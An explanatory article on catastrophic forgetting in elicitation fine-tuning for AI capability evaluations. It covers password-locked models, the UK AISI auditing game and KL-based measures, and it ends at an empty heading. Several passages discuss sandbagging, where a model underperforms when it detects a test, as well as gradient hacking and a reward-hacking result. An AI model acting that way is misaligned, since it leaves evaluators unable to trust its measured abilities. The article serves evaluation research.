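# Catastrophic forgetting when a model is fine-tuned to elicit a latent capability

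## Fine-tuning as a way to find hidden capabilities

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose existing abilities when further training gives it new ones. For example, a language model fine-tuned on legal documents may get worse at arithmetic. It can also make tests of a model's abilities inaccurate. Evaluators often fine-tune a model briefly before testing it, because it may have abilities that it doesn't show when simply asked. If this training also damages something the test depends on, such as general knowledge or the ability to follow instructions, the score will be too low, and the evaluators may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability they were testing for.

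### How language models learn

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function controlled by billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given text split into short pieces called tokens, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. In pretraining, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through the network and, at each position, adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The resulting model has learned a lot, but it mostly continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write more questions, as if continuing an exam. A second stage of training turns it into an assistant that answers questions.

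Developers use two methods in that second stage, and evaluators use both as well. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to reproduce demonstrations, which are worked answers to a task. SFT uses the same computation as pretraining, making each token of the demonstration more probable. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and training strengthens the ones that scored well. Text sampled from the current model is called on-policy data. RL uses such data by design, while SFT usually uses text that a person or another model wrote. SFT can therefore push a model toward answers it would almost never have produced. RL can only strengthen answers the model already produces occasionally, so it has nothing to strengthen if the model never produces a good one.

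Either method can change all of the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses fewer resources because it freezes them and trains small added matrices instead. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the developer trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8% as many. Deleting B and A restores the original model exactly. While they are attached, every input passes through W + BA, so LoRA can disturb old abilities too.

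### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

Whether a model "can" do something depends a good deal on how it is prompted. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found no rigorous definitions of what it means for a model to have a capability, so they proposed informal ones in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, which is one that does not itself supply the ability. In their example of translating single words from French, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. A capability is *hidden* from someone if some prompt brings it out but that person does not know which one.

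A capability can be hidden in this sense without anyone intending to hide it, and it may be hidden from an outside auditor but known to the developer. Under these definitions, one successful prompt is enough to show that a model has a capability, but failed prompts, however many, don't rule it out, because another prompt might have worked.

A *latent capability* is anything a model can do under some reasonable prompt or after light training, but does not show by default. This is slightly wider than Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of "possessing" a capability, which deliberately leaves out training because they wanted to capture what someone who can only send prompts could exploit. *Elicitation* is any procedure meant to make a model perform as well as it can, from a better prompt to a new round of training. *Elicitation fine-tuning* is further training of the weights to reveal a capability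 rather than teach one. The *starting model* is the model before that training, whether its developer had only pretrained it or had already made it into an assistant.

The amount of information in the training data is a rough guide to whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or taught it, though there is no sharp line between the two. A dozen worked translations cannot contain the vocabulary of French, so if a model trained on them can translate thousands of other words, it must have known those words already. A model trained on a hundred thousand word pairs may simply have learned them from the training set, just as it could have taken them from the dictionary in the prompt. Cases in between are hard to decide. Greenblatt and colleagues note the same difficulty in studies where a little fine-tuning undid a model's safety training, since it is not always clear whether the fine-tuning uncovered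 a hidden ability or restored a missing one. They avoided the problem by building password-locked models, which perform well only when the prompt contains a password, so the experimenter knows which abilities are hidden.

### Why evaluators train the model and do not only prompt it

The most practical reason to fine-tune is that a search through prompts can miss the right one. Small details of wording and format matter, including some that an evaluator might not think to vary. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Safety training makes the search harder. Developers train assistants to refuse certain requests, and sometimes apply "unlearning" methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge, but a growing body of work indicates that many of these methods only hide an ability. People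 keep discovering new jailbreaks (prompts that get around the training), so the best prompt known today gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. With fine-tuning, the evaluator adjusts the weights until the model gives good answers by default, instead of having to guess the words that bring them out.

Anyone with the model's weights, or with access to a service for fine-tuning it, can also train it as the evaluator can. A test that uses only prompts gives little evidence of what they could get the model to do.

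The third reason is sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability on an evaluation. Greenblatt and colleagues compare it to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions. A developer might train a model to look weak in front of auditors, or a model with aims of its own might underperform when it detects a test. A better prompt may do nothing in either case, but training at least moves the weights toward whatever produces the better answer.

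Fine-tuning has known limits as a way to find hidden capabilities. RL may never come across the good behavior, and SFT may need more demonstrations than are available or may fail to generalize from the demonstrated problems to others. A short round of training also does not show what the model could do with tools, inside a larger software system, or after a very large training run that taught it new skills. Forgetting is a different kind of failure because the training removes part of what the evaluator set out to measure. It is also why training can do worse than prompting, even though one would naturally expect it to do at least as well.

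Company policies mostly leave the choice of method to the evaluators. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) prescribes no elicitation method. The company's first policy included specifics such as spending 1% of compute on elicitation, but in October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of potential adversaries. That same month, in its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (keeping the best of several attempts) or chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing before it answers), though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets aside some areas of risk for which the company is still developing its elicitation techniques. According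 to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it also treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), but still applied it that September. Google works under version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on elicitation for its cybersecurity and manipulation tests and one on deliberate underperformance in its weapons tests. The European Commission describes the EU's code of practice as a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, with a safety chapter that concerns only providers of the most advanced models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement of the underlying rules was due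 to start on August 2, 2026.

### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting while asking whether small neural networks could model human memory. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that add one until it answered them all correctly, then trained it on the 17 that add two. After a single pass through the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones. During the first passes, it even got worse at 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which appeared in both sets.

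In a second experiment, McCloskey and Cohen compared the network with people by copying a 1959 study in which volunteers learned one list of word pairs and then another that reused the same cues. People still recalled about half of the first list after practicing the second, but the same amount of practice left the network with almost none of it. They tried a larger network, a different learning rate, extra practice on the first list and freezing some of the weights, but nothing reduced the forgetting enough to satisfy them. However, the network easily learned both lists when they trained it on both at once. That observation is the basis for replay, the practice of mixing general or earlier training data into the new data.

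Catastrophic forgetting happens because a network uses many of the same weights for different tasks. Training on a new task adjusts each weight to improve the new answers, without accounting for how the change affects the old ones.

A toy network with two weights can show catastrophic forgetting. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The old task is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), and the network does this with both weights equal to 1. The new task is to output 3 for the input (1, 0). Only the first weight affects that output, so training raises it to 3 and leaves the second alone, which changes the old answer from 2 to 4. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 satisfies both, and training on the two together would find that solution. The amount of forgetting also depends on how the old and new inputs overlap. If the new input were (1, −1), training would raise one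 weight by exactly as much as it lowered the other, and the old answer would stay at 2.

Modern language models have billions of weights and undergo long pretraining, and fine-tuning seldom erases an ability as completely as in the 1989 experiments. The term "catastrophic forgetting" is still used, however. Here, *forgetting* means any drop in performance that further training causes on tasks the starting model could do, whether the ability is gone or has only become harder to reach.

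### Measuring how far a model has moved

Comparing the weights before and after training says little about how much the behavior has changed, since a small change to some weights matters far more than a large change to others. Researchers therefore compare the probabilities that the two models give to the same answers. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over possible answers y,

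KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log [ P(y) / Q(y) ],

where the sum runs over all the answers. In words: draw answers from P, and ask how much more probable P makes them than Q does, on average and on a logarithmic scale. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

KL divergence depends on the order of P and Q, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Suppose a starting model gives each of two possible answers to a question half of the time, and after fine-tuning it gives the first answer 90% of the time and the second 10%. With natural logarithms, KL(trained ‖ starting) is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37, while KL(starting ‖ trained) is about 0.51. If training continues until the split is 99 to 1, the values become 0.64 and 1.61. As the probability of the second answer approaches zero, KL(trained ‖ starting) levels off near 0.69, while KL(starting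 ‖ trained) grows without limit. KL(starting ‖ trained), which averages over the starting model's answers, is therefore much more sensitive to the trained model dropping an answer it used to give.

The two orders also describe what the training methods aim at. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared forgetting under SFT and RL, and set out the connection by imagining an ideal model for the task. Minimizing the SFT loss amounts to minimizing KL(ideal ‖ trained), the *forward* direction; the two differ only by a constant. This direction penalizes the model for leaving uncovered any answer that the ideal model would give. RL, in the form they use, maximizes

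average reward − β · KL(trained ‖ starting),

where β sets the price of moving away from the starting model. That amounts to minimizing KL(trained ‖ ideal), the *reverse* direction, which penalizes the model for giving answers that the ideal model would rarely give.

The ideal model for RL gives each answer the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities total 1. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, and β at 0.05, a value that Chen and colleagues used, the multiplier for a correct answer is about 485 million. If the starting model answers correctly once in a million tries, the ideal model is right more than 99% of the time. But actual training may not reach that ideal. A run that samples ten thousand answers would probably never produce a correct one, and so would have no reward to learn from.

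### Gain and drop

KL divergence shows that a model has changed, not whether it has become better or worse at anything. For that, two simpler quantities from Chen and colleagues are useful. The *gain* is the accuracy of the trained model on the target task minus the accuracy of the starting model on the same task. The *drop* concerns a set of M other tasks that the training was not meant to affect:

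drop = (1/M) · Σ [ accuracy of starting model − accuracy of trained model ],

with the sum running over those M tasks. Chen and colleagues trained models on one task at a time, either following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions or reaching a given number by arithmetic. They then tested each model on the tasks it had not trained on, together with a set of mathematics problems and two sets of safety tests. A test used in this way, before and after fine-tuning, is a retention test. Evaluators can also repeat it on each checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point during training, to see when the damage begins.

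The drop and the gain can both be misleading. The drop is an average, so a fall of 12 points on one test and no change on three others gives a drop of only 3 points, even if the test with the lower score measures exactly the skill the target task needs. It also counts only correct answers, so it doesn't measure a loss of calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The gain has a more serious problem because it is a net figure. A gain of 10 points on the target task may mean that training uncovered 10 points of hidden ability and harmed nothing, or that it uncovered 25 points and destroyed 15.

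## How forgetting makes a capability look weaker than it is

Forgetting is one reason a model can score lower after fine-tuning than it does with the best prompt alone. We would otherwise expect fine-tuning to reveal at least as much as prompting, because an evaluator can change a model's behavior in more ways by adjusting its weights than by rewording its input, and can still add the best known prompt after training.

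### The argument and its hidden premise

Several theoretical results support the idea that weights are more flexible than prompts. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) describes a network and two training examples that no prompt of any length can make the network reproduce, although training some of its weights can. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to predict flips of coins with random biases. In theory, a long enough prompt can adapt such a network to a single coin with a bias of 0.2. No prompt can adapt it perfectly to an equal mixture of coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, because a longer prompt moves the network's predictions closer to those for one particular coin. Training the weights can adapt the network to the mixture.

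There is also a theoretical reason why a search through prompts can miss the best one. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that finding the best text prompt of reasonable length is NP-hard, so no known fast method always works. The proof concerns the worst case, so prompts for ordinary tasks may still be easy to find.

To see what the argument leaves out, let S(w, p) be the score of a model with weights w and prompt p, and let w₀ be the weights of the starting model. Then

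max over w and p of S(w, p) ≥ max over p of S(w₀, p),

because w₀ is one of the options on the left. But training doesn't try every possible set of weights and keep the best. It makes the demonstrations more probable, or the reward higher, and ends at one particular set of weights, w₁. The evaluator actually needs

max over p of S(w₁, p) ≥ max over p of S(w₀, p),

and nothing guarantees this. The hidden premise is that training leaves intact the other skills that the task needs.

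*When can we trust model evaluations?* (Hubinger, 2023) considers tests in which the fine-tuning examples come from the same distribution as the test questions. Hubinger argued that the key assumption behind these tests is that the model does not gradient hack, meaning that it does not deliberately interfere with its own training. He thought gradient hacking would be very difficult, so he expected the tests to be generally reliable. He does not include forgetting among the conditions he discusses.

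That is fairly reasonable for the tests Hubinger had in mind. If the training questions require the same facts and answer format as the test, forgetting either would increase the training loss, and further training would tend to correct it. However, evaluators often have only a few demonstrations, or only demonstrations of easier tasks. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) points out that a developer may also deliberately make the training and test sets different, so that training reveals a skill without teaching it. But then forgetting a skill that only the test requires would not increase the training loss, so further training would not tend to correct it.

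Forgetting can make a fine-tuned model perform worse than the model it came from. *Synthesis by Design* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned version of Qwen-2-7B scored 39.7% on a set of mathematics problems, while the starting model scored 46.2%. About 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong, which implies that only about 2.6% went from wrong to right. The training was meant to improve the model rather than to evaluate it, but an evaluator who tested only the fine-tuned version would have underestimated the original.

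If an evaluator scores the starting model and every checkpoint, each with the best known prompt, and uses the highest score, the result can't be lower than the one from prompting alone, apart from random variation, because the starting model is one of the candidates. The best prompt may differ between checkpoints, though. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026) showed in a simplified model that training all of the attention weights, which control how the model combines information from different parts of its input, can reduce the model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt. A prompt full of worked examples might therefore help the starting model much more than the trained one.

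### A task with three requirements

Suppose a model succeeds at a test question only if it makes a proper attempt, knows the relevant facts and gives its answer in the correct format. If these are independent, the score is the product of their probabilities.

| | Proper attempt | Relevant facts | Correct format | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, default prompt | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 7.6% |
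| Perfect elicitation | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 72.2% |
| Elicitation fine-tuning with forgetting | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 49.4% |
| Starting model, better prompt | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 49.4% |

Perfect elicitation changes only the first number, because the model already has the facts and can use the format. The resulting score, 72.2%, is the model's latent capability. If fine-tuning also causes forgetting, the score is 22.8 points too low.

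The evaluator might not notice the forgetting, because the score still rose from 7.6% to 49.4%. More frequent attempts multiplied it by 9.5, and forgetting multiplied it by 0.68. If the starting model had already made a proper attempt more than 65% of the time, the same training would have lowered its score, and the damage would have been obvious. Forgetting is therefore easiest to miss when a capability is well hidden, which is also when evaluators have the most reason to fine-tune.

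The better prompt and fine-tuning both give scores that are too low, but for different reasons. Because two quite different methods agree, evaluators could take the result as confirmed. The prompted model still fails to make a proper attempt 35% of the time, while the trained model tries but has lost some facts and often gets the format wrong. Taking the higher of the two scores satisfies the guarantee that fine-tuning does no worse than prompting, but that score is still 22.8 points too low.

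Real models show a similar pattern. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that developers had fine-tuned on mathematics, using problems that also set rules for the answer, such as writing only in lowercase. Average correctness rose from 40.6% before fine-tuning to 65.0% after, but the score for following the rules fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. If the two were independent, the chance of getting both right would have fallen from about 20% to about 14%, so a test that required both would show a decline even though the models had become much better at mathematics.

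The example probably exaggerates the loss of facts. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning lowered scores on an instruction-following test by about 8 to 15 points but hardly changed scores on tests of general knowledge. Given these results, a 15-point drop in correct formatting is plausible, but the same drop in factual knowledge is large.

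Independence is also a simplification, because a model may make most of its formatting mistakes on questions it would have got wrong anyway. If it knows the facts for 65% of questions and uses the correct format for 80%, it does both for between 45% and 65%. If it also makes a proper attempt on 95% of questions, independently of the other two factors, its score could be anywhere from 42.8% to 61.8%. The corresponding range for the undamaged model is 71.3% to 76.0%. Forgetting lowers the score in every case, by anywhere from 10 to 33 points.

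The example also assumes the model uses each skill only once. In a long task, small losses accumulate. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a ten-step task about 60% of the time, but at 90% per step that falls to about 35%. The loss may be smaller if the model can check its work and try again.

### Why the score tends to rise and then fall

Elicitation is often much faster than forgetting. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports that if a model already has a skill, a single example is often enough to unlock a large fraction of its maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the missing performance. Once the model is using the skill, more training helps less and less but can keep damaging other abilities. When it does, the score rises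 quickly, peaks and then slowly declines.

An extension of the three-factor example shows this. Suppose that after t training steps, the probability of a proper attempt is 0.95 − 0.85 · e^(−t/50), which starts at 0.10 and is above 0.90 by step 150. Suppose also that the probability of having both the facts and the format starts at 0.76 and declines slowly, as 0.76 · e^(−t/2000). The score, which is the product of the two probabilities, rises from 7.6% to a peak of 64.4% at about step 180, then falls to 49.4% by about step 760.

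Even the best checkpoint scores nearly 8 points below the true 72.2%, because some forgetting happens before elicitation is complete. If forgetting were ten times slower, the peak score would be 71.0%. Stopping at the right time reduces the error, but getting close to the true value also requires slowing the forgetting.

How fast a model forgets depends a lot on the training settings. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained a model to use software tools, varying the learning rate (how large each update is) and the batch size (how many examples go into each update). One run scored only 1.03 points lower on tool use than a run with higher values of both, but 9.27 points higher on a collection of earlier abilities. Someone who looked only at the tool-use score would have picked the run that forgot more. But in a capability evaluation, that forgetting matters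 only if the test requires one of the lost abilities.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, measured a rise and fall of this kind. They trained models on a game in which the player combines the numbers on four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 during training, but the researchers also tested the models on a version where they counted as 11, 12 and 13. One model learned the answer format by checkpoint 50 and continued to improve on the changed version until about checkpoint 140. Its accuracy on that version then declined, while its accuracy under the original rules kept rising. The loss on new examples under the original rules kept falling, so the usual check for overtraining would not have revealed the decline.

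Performance doesn't always peak early. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated tasks for 50 passes through the data. Its loss on held-out data began to rise within the first few passes, but its success rate could keep improving long afterward, even on tasks harder than those in training. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the loss was still improving after performance had peaked. An evaluator therefore can't find the best checkpoint from the loss alone and has to run the actual test on several checkpoints.

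### When training teaches the skill

Fine-tuning can also make a latent capability look stronger than it was. Roger (2023) warned in *Password-locked models* that fine-tuning may give too loose an upper bound on what a model can do, because it can teach the model new skills. The score alone often doesn't show whether fine-tuning taught a skill or elicited it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a hidden skill and a model without it can start from the same score, and training can improve both.

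Donoway and colleagues propose measuring how much the model had to learn in order to improve. During the first pass through the training data, the evaluator records the model's loss on each example just before training on it. The excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = Σ [ loss on the example before training on it − final model's average loss on new examples ],

with the sum running over the training examples. A large improvement with a small EDL suggests elicitation, while teaching requires much more information. *Bits That Count* puts the difference at orders of magnitude for comparable performance.

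Forgetting can also distort this measure. If it makes the final model worse on new examples, the final loss goes up and the EDL goes down. A run in which the model learned a lot but also forgot some things could therefore look more like elicitation than it was. Donoway and colleagues note that the EDL can even be negative on average, for instance when training continues far too long.

Another approach is to give the same training to a control model known to lack the skill. The control's improvement gives a rough idea of how much the training taught. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, using pairs of models in which only one had a hidden behavior, such as overlooking flaws in a user's reasoning. When they trained too many of the parameters, the control learned the behavior too and the difference between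 the models disappeared. When they trained too few, neither model learned anything. In between, usually at 3% to 10% of the parameters for these pairs, the model with the hidden behavior showed it much more strongly than the control. Any of the models could have imitated these behaviors, unlike a difficult skill, so the same percentages may not work for capability tests.

The effects of teaching and forgetting can also cancel out. Suppose that in the three-factor example, some of the training questions cover the same material as the test. Training raises the probability of knowing the facts from 0.80 to 0.95, but lowers the probability of a correct format from 0.95 to 0.80. With the probability of a proper attempt at 0.95, the score is 72.2%, which is the correct value. Correcting only one of the two errors then makes the estimate worse. If the evaluator fixes the formatting problem, the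 score rises to 85.7%. If the evaluator instead removes the overlapping questions, the model no longer learns the extra facts and the score falls to 60.8%.

### Which error matters more

For a safety decision, underestimating a capability is usually worse than overestimating it. Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that gives an upper bound on how a model will score on some measure of risk, and a score that forgetting has lowered may not be an upper bound. Suppose a developer requires extra safeguards for any model that scores above 60% on a dangerous task. The model in the example can reach 72.2%, but the developer measures 49.4% and releases it without the safeguards. Someone else might then reach the higher score with a better prompt or more careful fine-tuning. Redwood Research would allow some imprecision in elicitation if a safety margin covers it, but a developer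 can't choose a sensible margin without knowing roughly how much the training lowers the score.

Overestimating a capability can lead to unnecessary restrictions, but it isn't always a mistake for safety purposes. If outsiders can fine-tune the model, they may be able to teach it the same skill, so the higher score reflects a real risk. Whether fine-tuning teaches the skill or elicits it still matters, because that affects who could get the model to use it. Donoway and colleagues argue that people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent capability, while teaching a new one takes more information.

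When the claim is that the starting model already had a skill, overestimation is the more serious error, because the claim is false if fine-tuning taught the model that skill. Forgetting only weakens the evidence for the claim. Underestimation is more serious when the claim is that a model lacks something, such as dangerous knowledge that an unlearning method was meant to remove. A low score after fine-tuning is poor evidence that unlearning worked if the fine-tuning itself could have removed the knowledge.

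## What elicitation experiments have found

Most experiments on elicitation use password-locked models, because with an ordinary model nobody knows what score fine-tuning should have produced.

### A test with a known answer

To make a password-locked model, researchers collect answers to the same questions from a strong model and a weak one. They then train a third model to reproduce the strong model's answers when the prompt contains a password and the weak model's answers when it doesn't. They treat the third model's score with the password as its ceiling, and try to bring out the ability without the password. If the model scores 20% by default and 60% with the password, and fine-tuning raises its default score to 50%, fine-tuning has closed three quarters of the gap.

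The password also helps explain why an attempt at elicitation failed. If the model still scores well with the password, the ability survived the training, but the training didn't elicit it. If the score with the password has collapsed too, the training has probably damaged the ability, although it may only have broken the link between the password and the good answers. Evaluators of ordinary models have no equivalent check, because those models have no password.

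These locks may be easier to open than natural ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that specially training the strong behavior into their models may have made it easier to bring back. They also fine-tuned some locked models on more of the weak answers, which should have changed nothing, but accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. In a separate experiment with very small networks, a lock present from the start of training took two to four times as much data to undo as one added later by fine-tuning.

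### When reinforcement learning has nothing to reward

An early test of RL went badly. In *Password-locked models*, Roger trained four small Pythia models (160 million to 1.4 billion parameters) to add single-digit numbers. The training examples had the right answer for sums of up to six numbers. For seven to ten numbers, they had the right answer only if the prompt contained the password, and otherwise they gave the sum of the first six. Given 2 + 3 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 5 + 2 without the password, a locked model should answer 16 instead of 18.

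Roger first fine-tuned the models on short sums with correct answers, then applied RL with a small KL penalty to sums of all lengths without the password. In all four runs, accuracy on the long sums without the password barely rose. The two smaller models still did much better with the password, so they had kept the ability but RL had failed to elicit it. In the 1-billion- and 1.4-billion-parameter models, Roger observed catastrophic forgetting, which suggests that they could no longer do the long sums well even with the password. An evaluator without the password would have seen low scores in all four runs, although the training had apparently damaged the ability in only two.

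Four runs on one task are weak evidence of how often this happens, and later experiments mostly find that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. The two larger models had scored lower than they should have with the password even before RL began, which Roger attributed to too little training or a poor learning rate. He thought longer training and more expertise might make RL work on this task. Still, the small KL penalty did not prevent the damage.

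RL did much better on a second task, writing product reviews with as high a star rating as possible. It succeeded even with a model that had learned only from reviews of three stars or fewer. But the models often lost most of their variety and wrote the same generic praise, such as "excellent product", for everything. They still earned the maximum rating because it didn't measure variety.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried RL on larger models, with about 7 billion parameters. In expert iteration, one of their methods, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and the researchers trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining bugs, but only when the locked model's default answers were good enough. It worked less well on competition mathematics when the default answers imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics. When the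 default output was random tokens, the model produced no good behavior for RL to strengthen.

One of these RL experiments also shows that a falling score doesn't always mean forgetting. The researchers rewarded code according to a rating from GPT-3.5, instead of rewarding it only when it passed the tests. Learning was a little faster, but the code eventually got worse because the highest-rated programs were not always correct. The model was getting better at earning the reward, but the reward no longer matched what the researchers wanted.

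### How little training is enough

SFT needs few demonstrations if they are good. Greenblatt and colleagues tested it on programming, competition mathematics, explaining bugs in code, and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. On the tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 were not much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred. The researchers suggest that a long answer gives the model more information than a multiple-choice answer and is harder to memorize. A choice among four letters carries at most two bits. With enough good demonstrations, accuracy came close to the ceiling on every task except explaining bugs.

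When training on one demonstration, the researchers went over the same text 256, 512 or 1,024 times and reported whichever number of repetitions gave the best test score. Even this much repetition didn't ruin the model for other problems. The low learning rate, 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ for the tasks with long answers, may have helped.

The demonstrations didn't have to cover the whole test. Training on 512 problems from one branch of mathematics, or from one level of difficulty, worked about as well as training on a mixture. When a model was locked on both programming and mathematics, training on one also unlocked the other. These results are encouraging because forgetting should be most dangerous when the training examples are narrower than the test. The results for MMLU depended more on the subject.

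A later study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), applied the same idea to much larger models. It describes a contest organized by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One team built five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team tried to identify the sandbagging ones. These two, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters. The first team had trained them to imitate a much weaker Llama model unless given a password. Cedar did this on many kinds of task, while Oak did it only on tasks that required software tools.

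For each test, the second team chose a problem that Claude Opus 4 consistently solved and the model being tested consistently failed. They trained the model on Claude's solution for up to 64 passes, tuning the learning rate by hand between 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ so that the model would master the problem about halfway through. They then kept the best-scoring of six checkpoints. One of the six was the untrained model, so forgetting could shrink the recorded gains but could not turn them into losses.

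Some of the results below come from after the contest, when the researchers had more time. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of reasoning problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult science questions. In the capture-the-flag test, a model must use software tools to find hidden text in a practice environment.

| Model and test | Default | With password | After one demonstration | Original Llama | Original Llama after one demonstration |
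|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | 75% | 90% | 92% | 89% | 91% |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond | 37% | 45% | 54% | 49% | 55% |
| Cedar, capture-the-flag | 31% | 58% | 59% | 56% | 63% |
| Oak, capture-the-flag | 28% | 41% | 64% | 56% | 63% |

In every row, training on one demonstration raised the locked model's score above its score with the password, so the password score was not the most the model could achieve. The original Llama after the same kind of training is a better comparison, and three of the four results are within a point of matching it. Cedar is 4 points short on capture-the-flag, but that is only about three of the test's 78 problems.

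Training on one demonstration raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. Taylor and colleagues warn that the larger number could mislead someone trying to judge how much of Oak's ability was hidden. The original Llama's scores help explain the difference. With the password, Oak scored 41%, 15 points below the original, so the locking had either damaged its ability to do the task or left the password only partly effective. Training on the demonstration made up those 15 points and added another 8, close to the roughly 6 points the original gained from the same training.

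Oak failed mainly because it used the wrong name for one field in its requests to the software tools, so the software rejected them. The team that built Oak noted that software that tolerated such errors might have removed the difference between the locked and unlocked model. One correct example would show Oak the right format, which may be why so little training helped so much.

The contest also produced some accidental forgetting. To confuse the other team, the first team trained two honest models, Baobab and Maple, to behave strangely, but meant to do so without making them worse at anything. They trained Baobab on correct answers from stronger models, written with double negatives and unnecessary repetition. Its score rose from 82% to 92% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 42% to 55% on GPQA Diamond, but fell from 63% to 52% on capture-the-flag. An evaluator who looked only at its question-answering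 scores would have missed that drop. They trained Maple to switch languages while solving school mathematics problems, and its capture-the-flag score fell from 52% to 41%.

A single demonstration can also teach a model how to do a task. Baobab's success rate at tic-tac-toe rose from 28% to 98% after it saw one good game. Its opponent always played the same way, so Baobab could win or draw by copying the moves it had seen. The improvement is therefore very little evidence of whether Baobab could play before.

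### When the demonstrations do not suit the model

Good demonstrations may not exist, especially if the model is better at the task than the people or models available to write them. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this by training their locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The locked models ended up more accurate than Llama 7B but often far below the ceiling, no matter how many demonstrations they were trained on. They thought this weakened the conclusions of evaluations such as Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

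Such a shortfall could come from forgetting or from learning to imitate worse answers. Three results from the same study suggest that imitation is the main cause. Training on better demonstrations brought most tasks close to the ceiling, so fine-tuning itself did little harm. If training first unlocked the ability and then eroded it, accuracy might peak and then fall. The researchers saw this only in mathematics with Llama 7B's answers, and the effect was small. Models trained on a few mediocre answers before RL also often reached high accuracy in fewer steps than with RL alone, which would be hard to explain if those answers had destroyed the ability.

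Forgetting and copying bad answers call for different remedies. Mixing in general data might protect a model from forgetting, but it wouldn't stop the model from copying bad answers. To prevent copying, the evaluator needs better demonstrations or a way to reward correct answers. The two problems may still overlap a little, since Greenblatt and colleagues found that when RL was to follow, it was best to stop training on mediocre answers before accuracy peaked.

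Even good demonstrations can be unsuitable for training a particular model. On the bug-explanation task, models trained on reference explanations written by GPT-4 stayed well below the ceiling, while those trained on explanations from the strong model that had served as the original target reached it. The researchers think this is probably because the locked model could not imitate GPT-4's explanations well.

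Taylor and colleagues raise a related concern about reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. These models often develop distinctive ways of reasoning, which fine-tuning on another model's demonstrations could disrupt. The Llama models in the contest were not reasoning models, so the success with single demonstrations doesn't address this concern. This gap is serious because today's leading models are reasoning models, and a test of their full ability depends on their chains of thought.

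### Training models not to refuse

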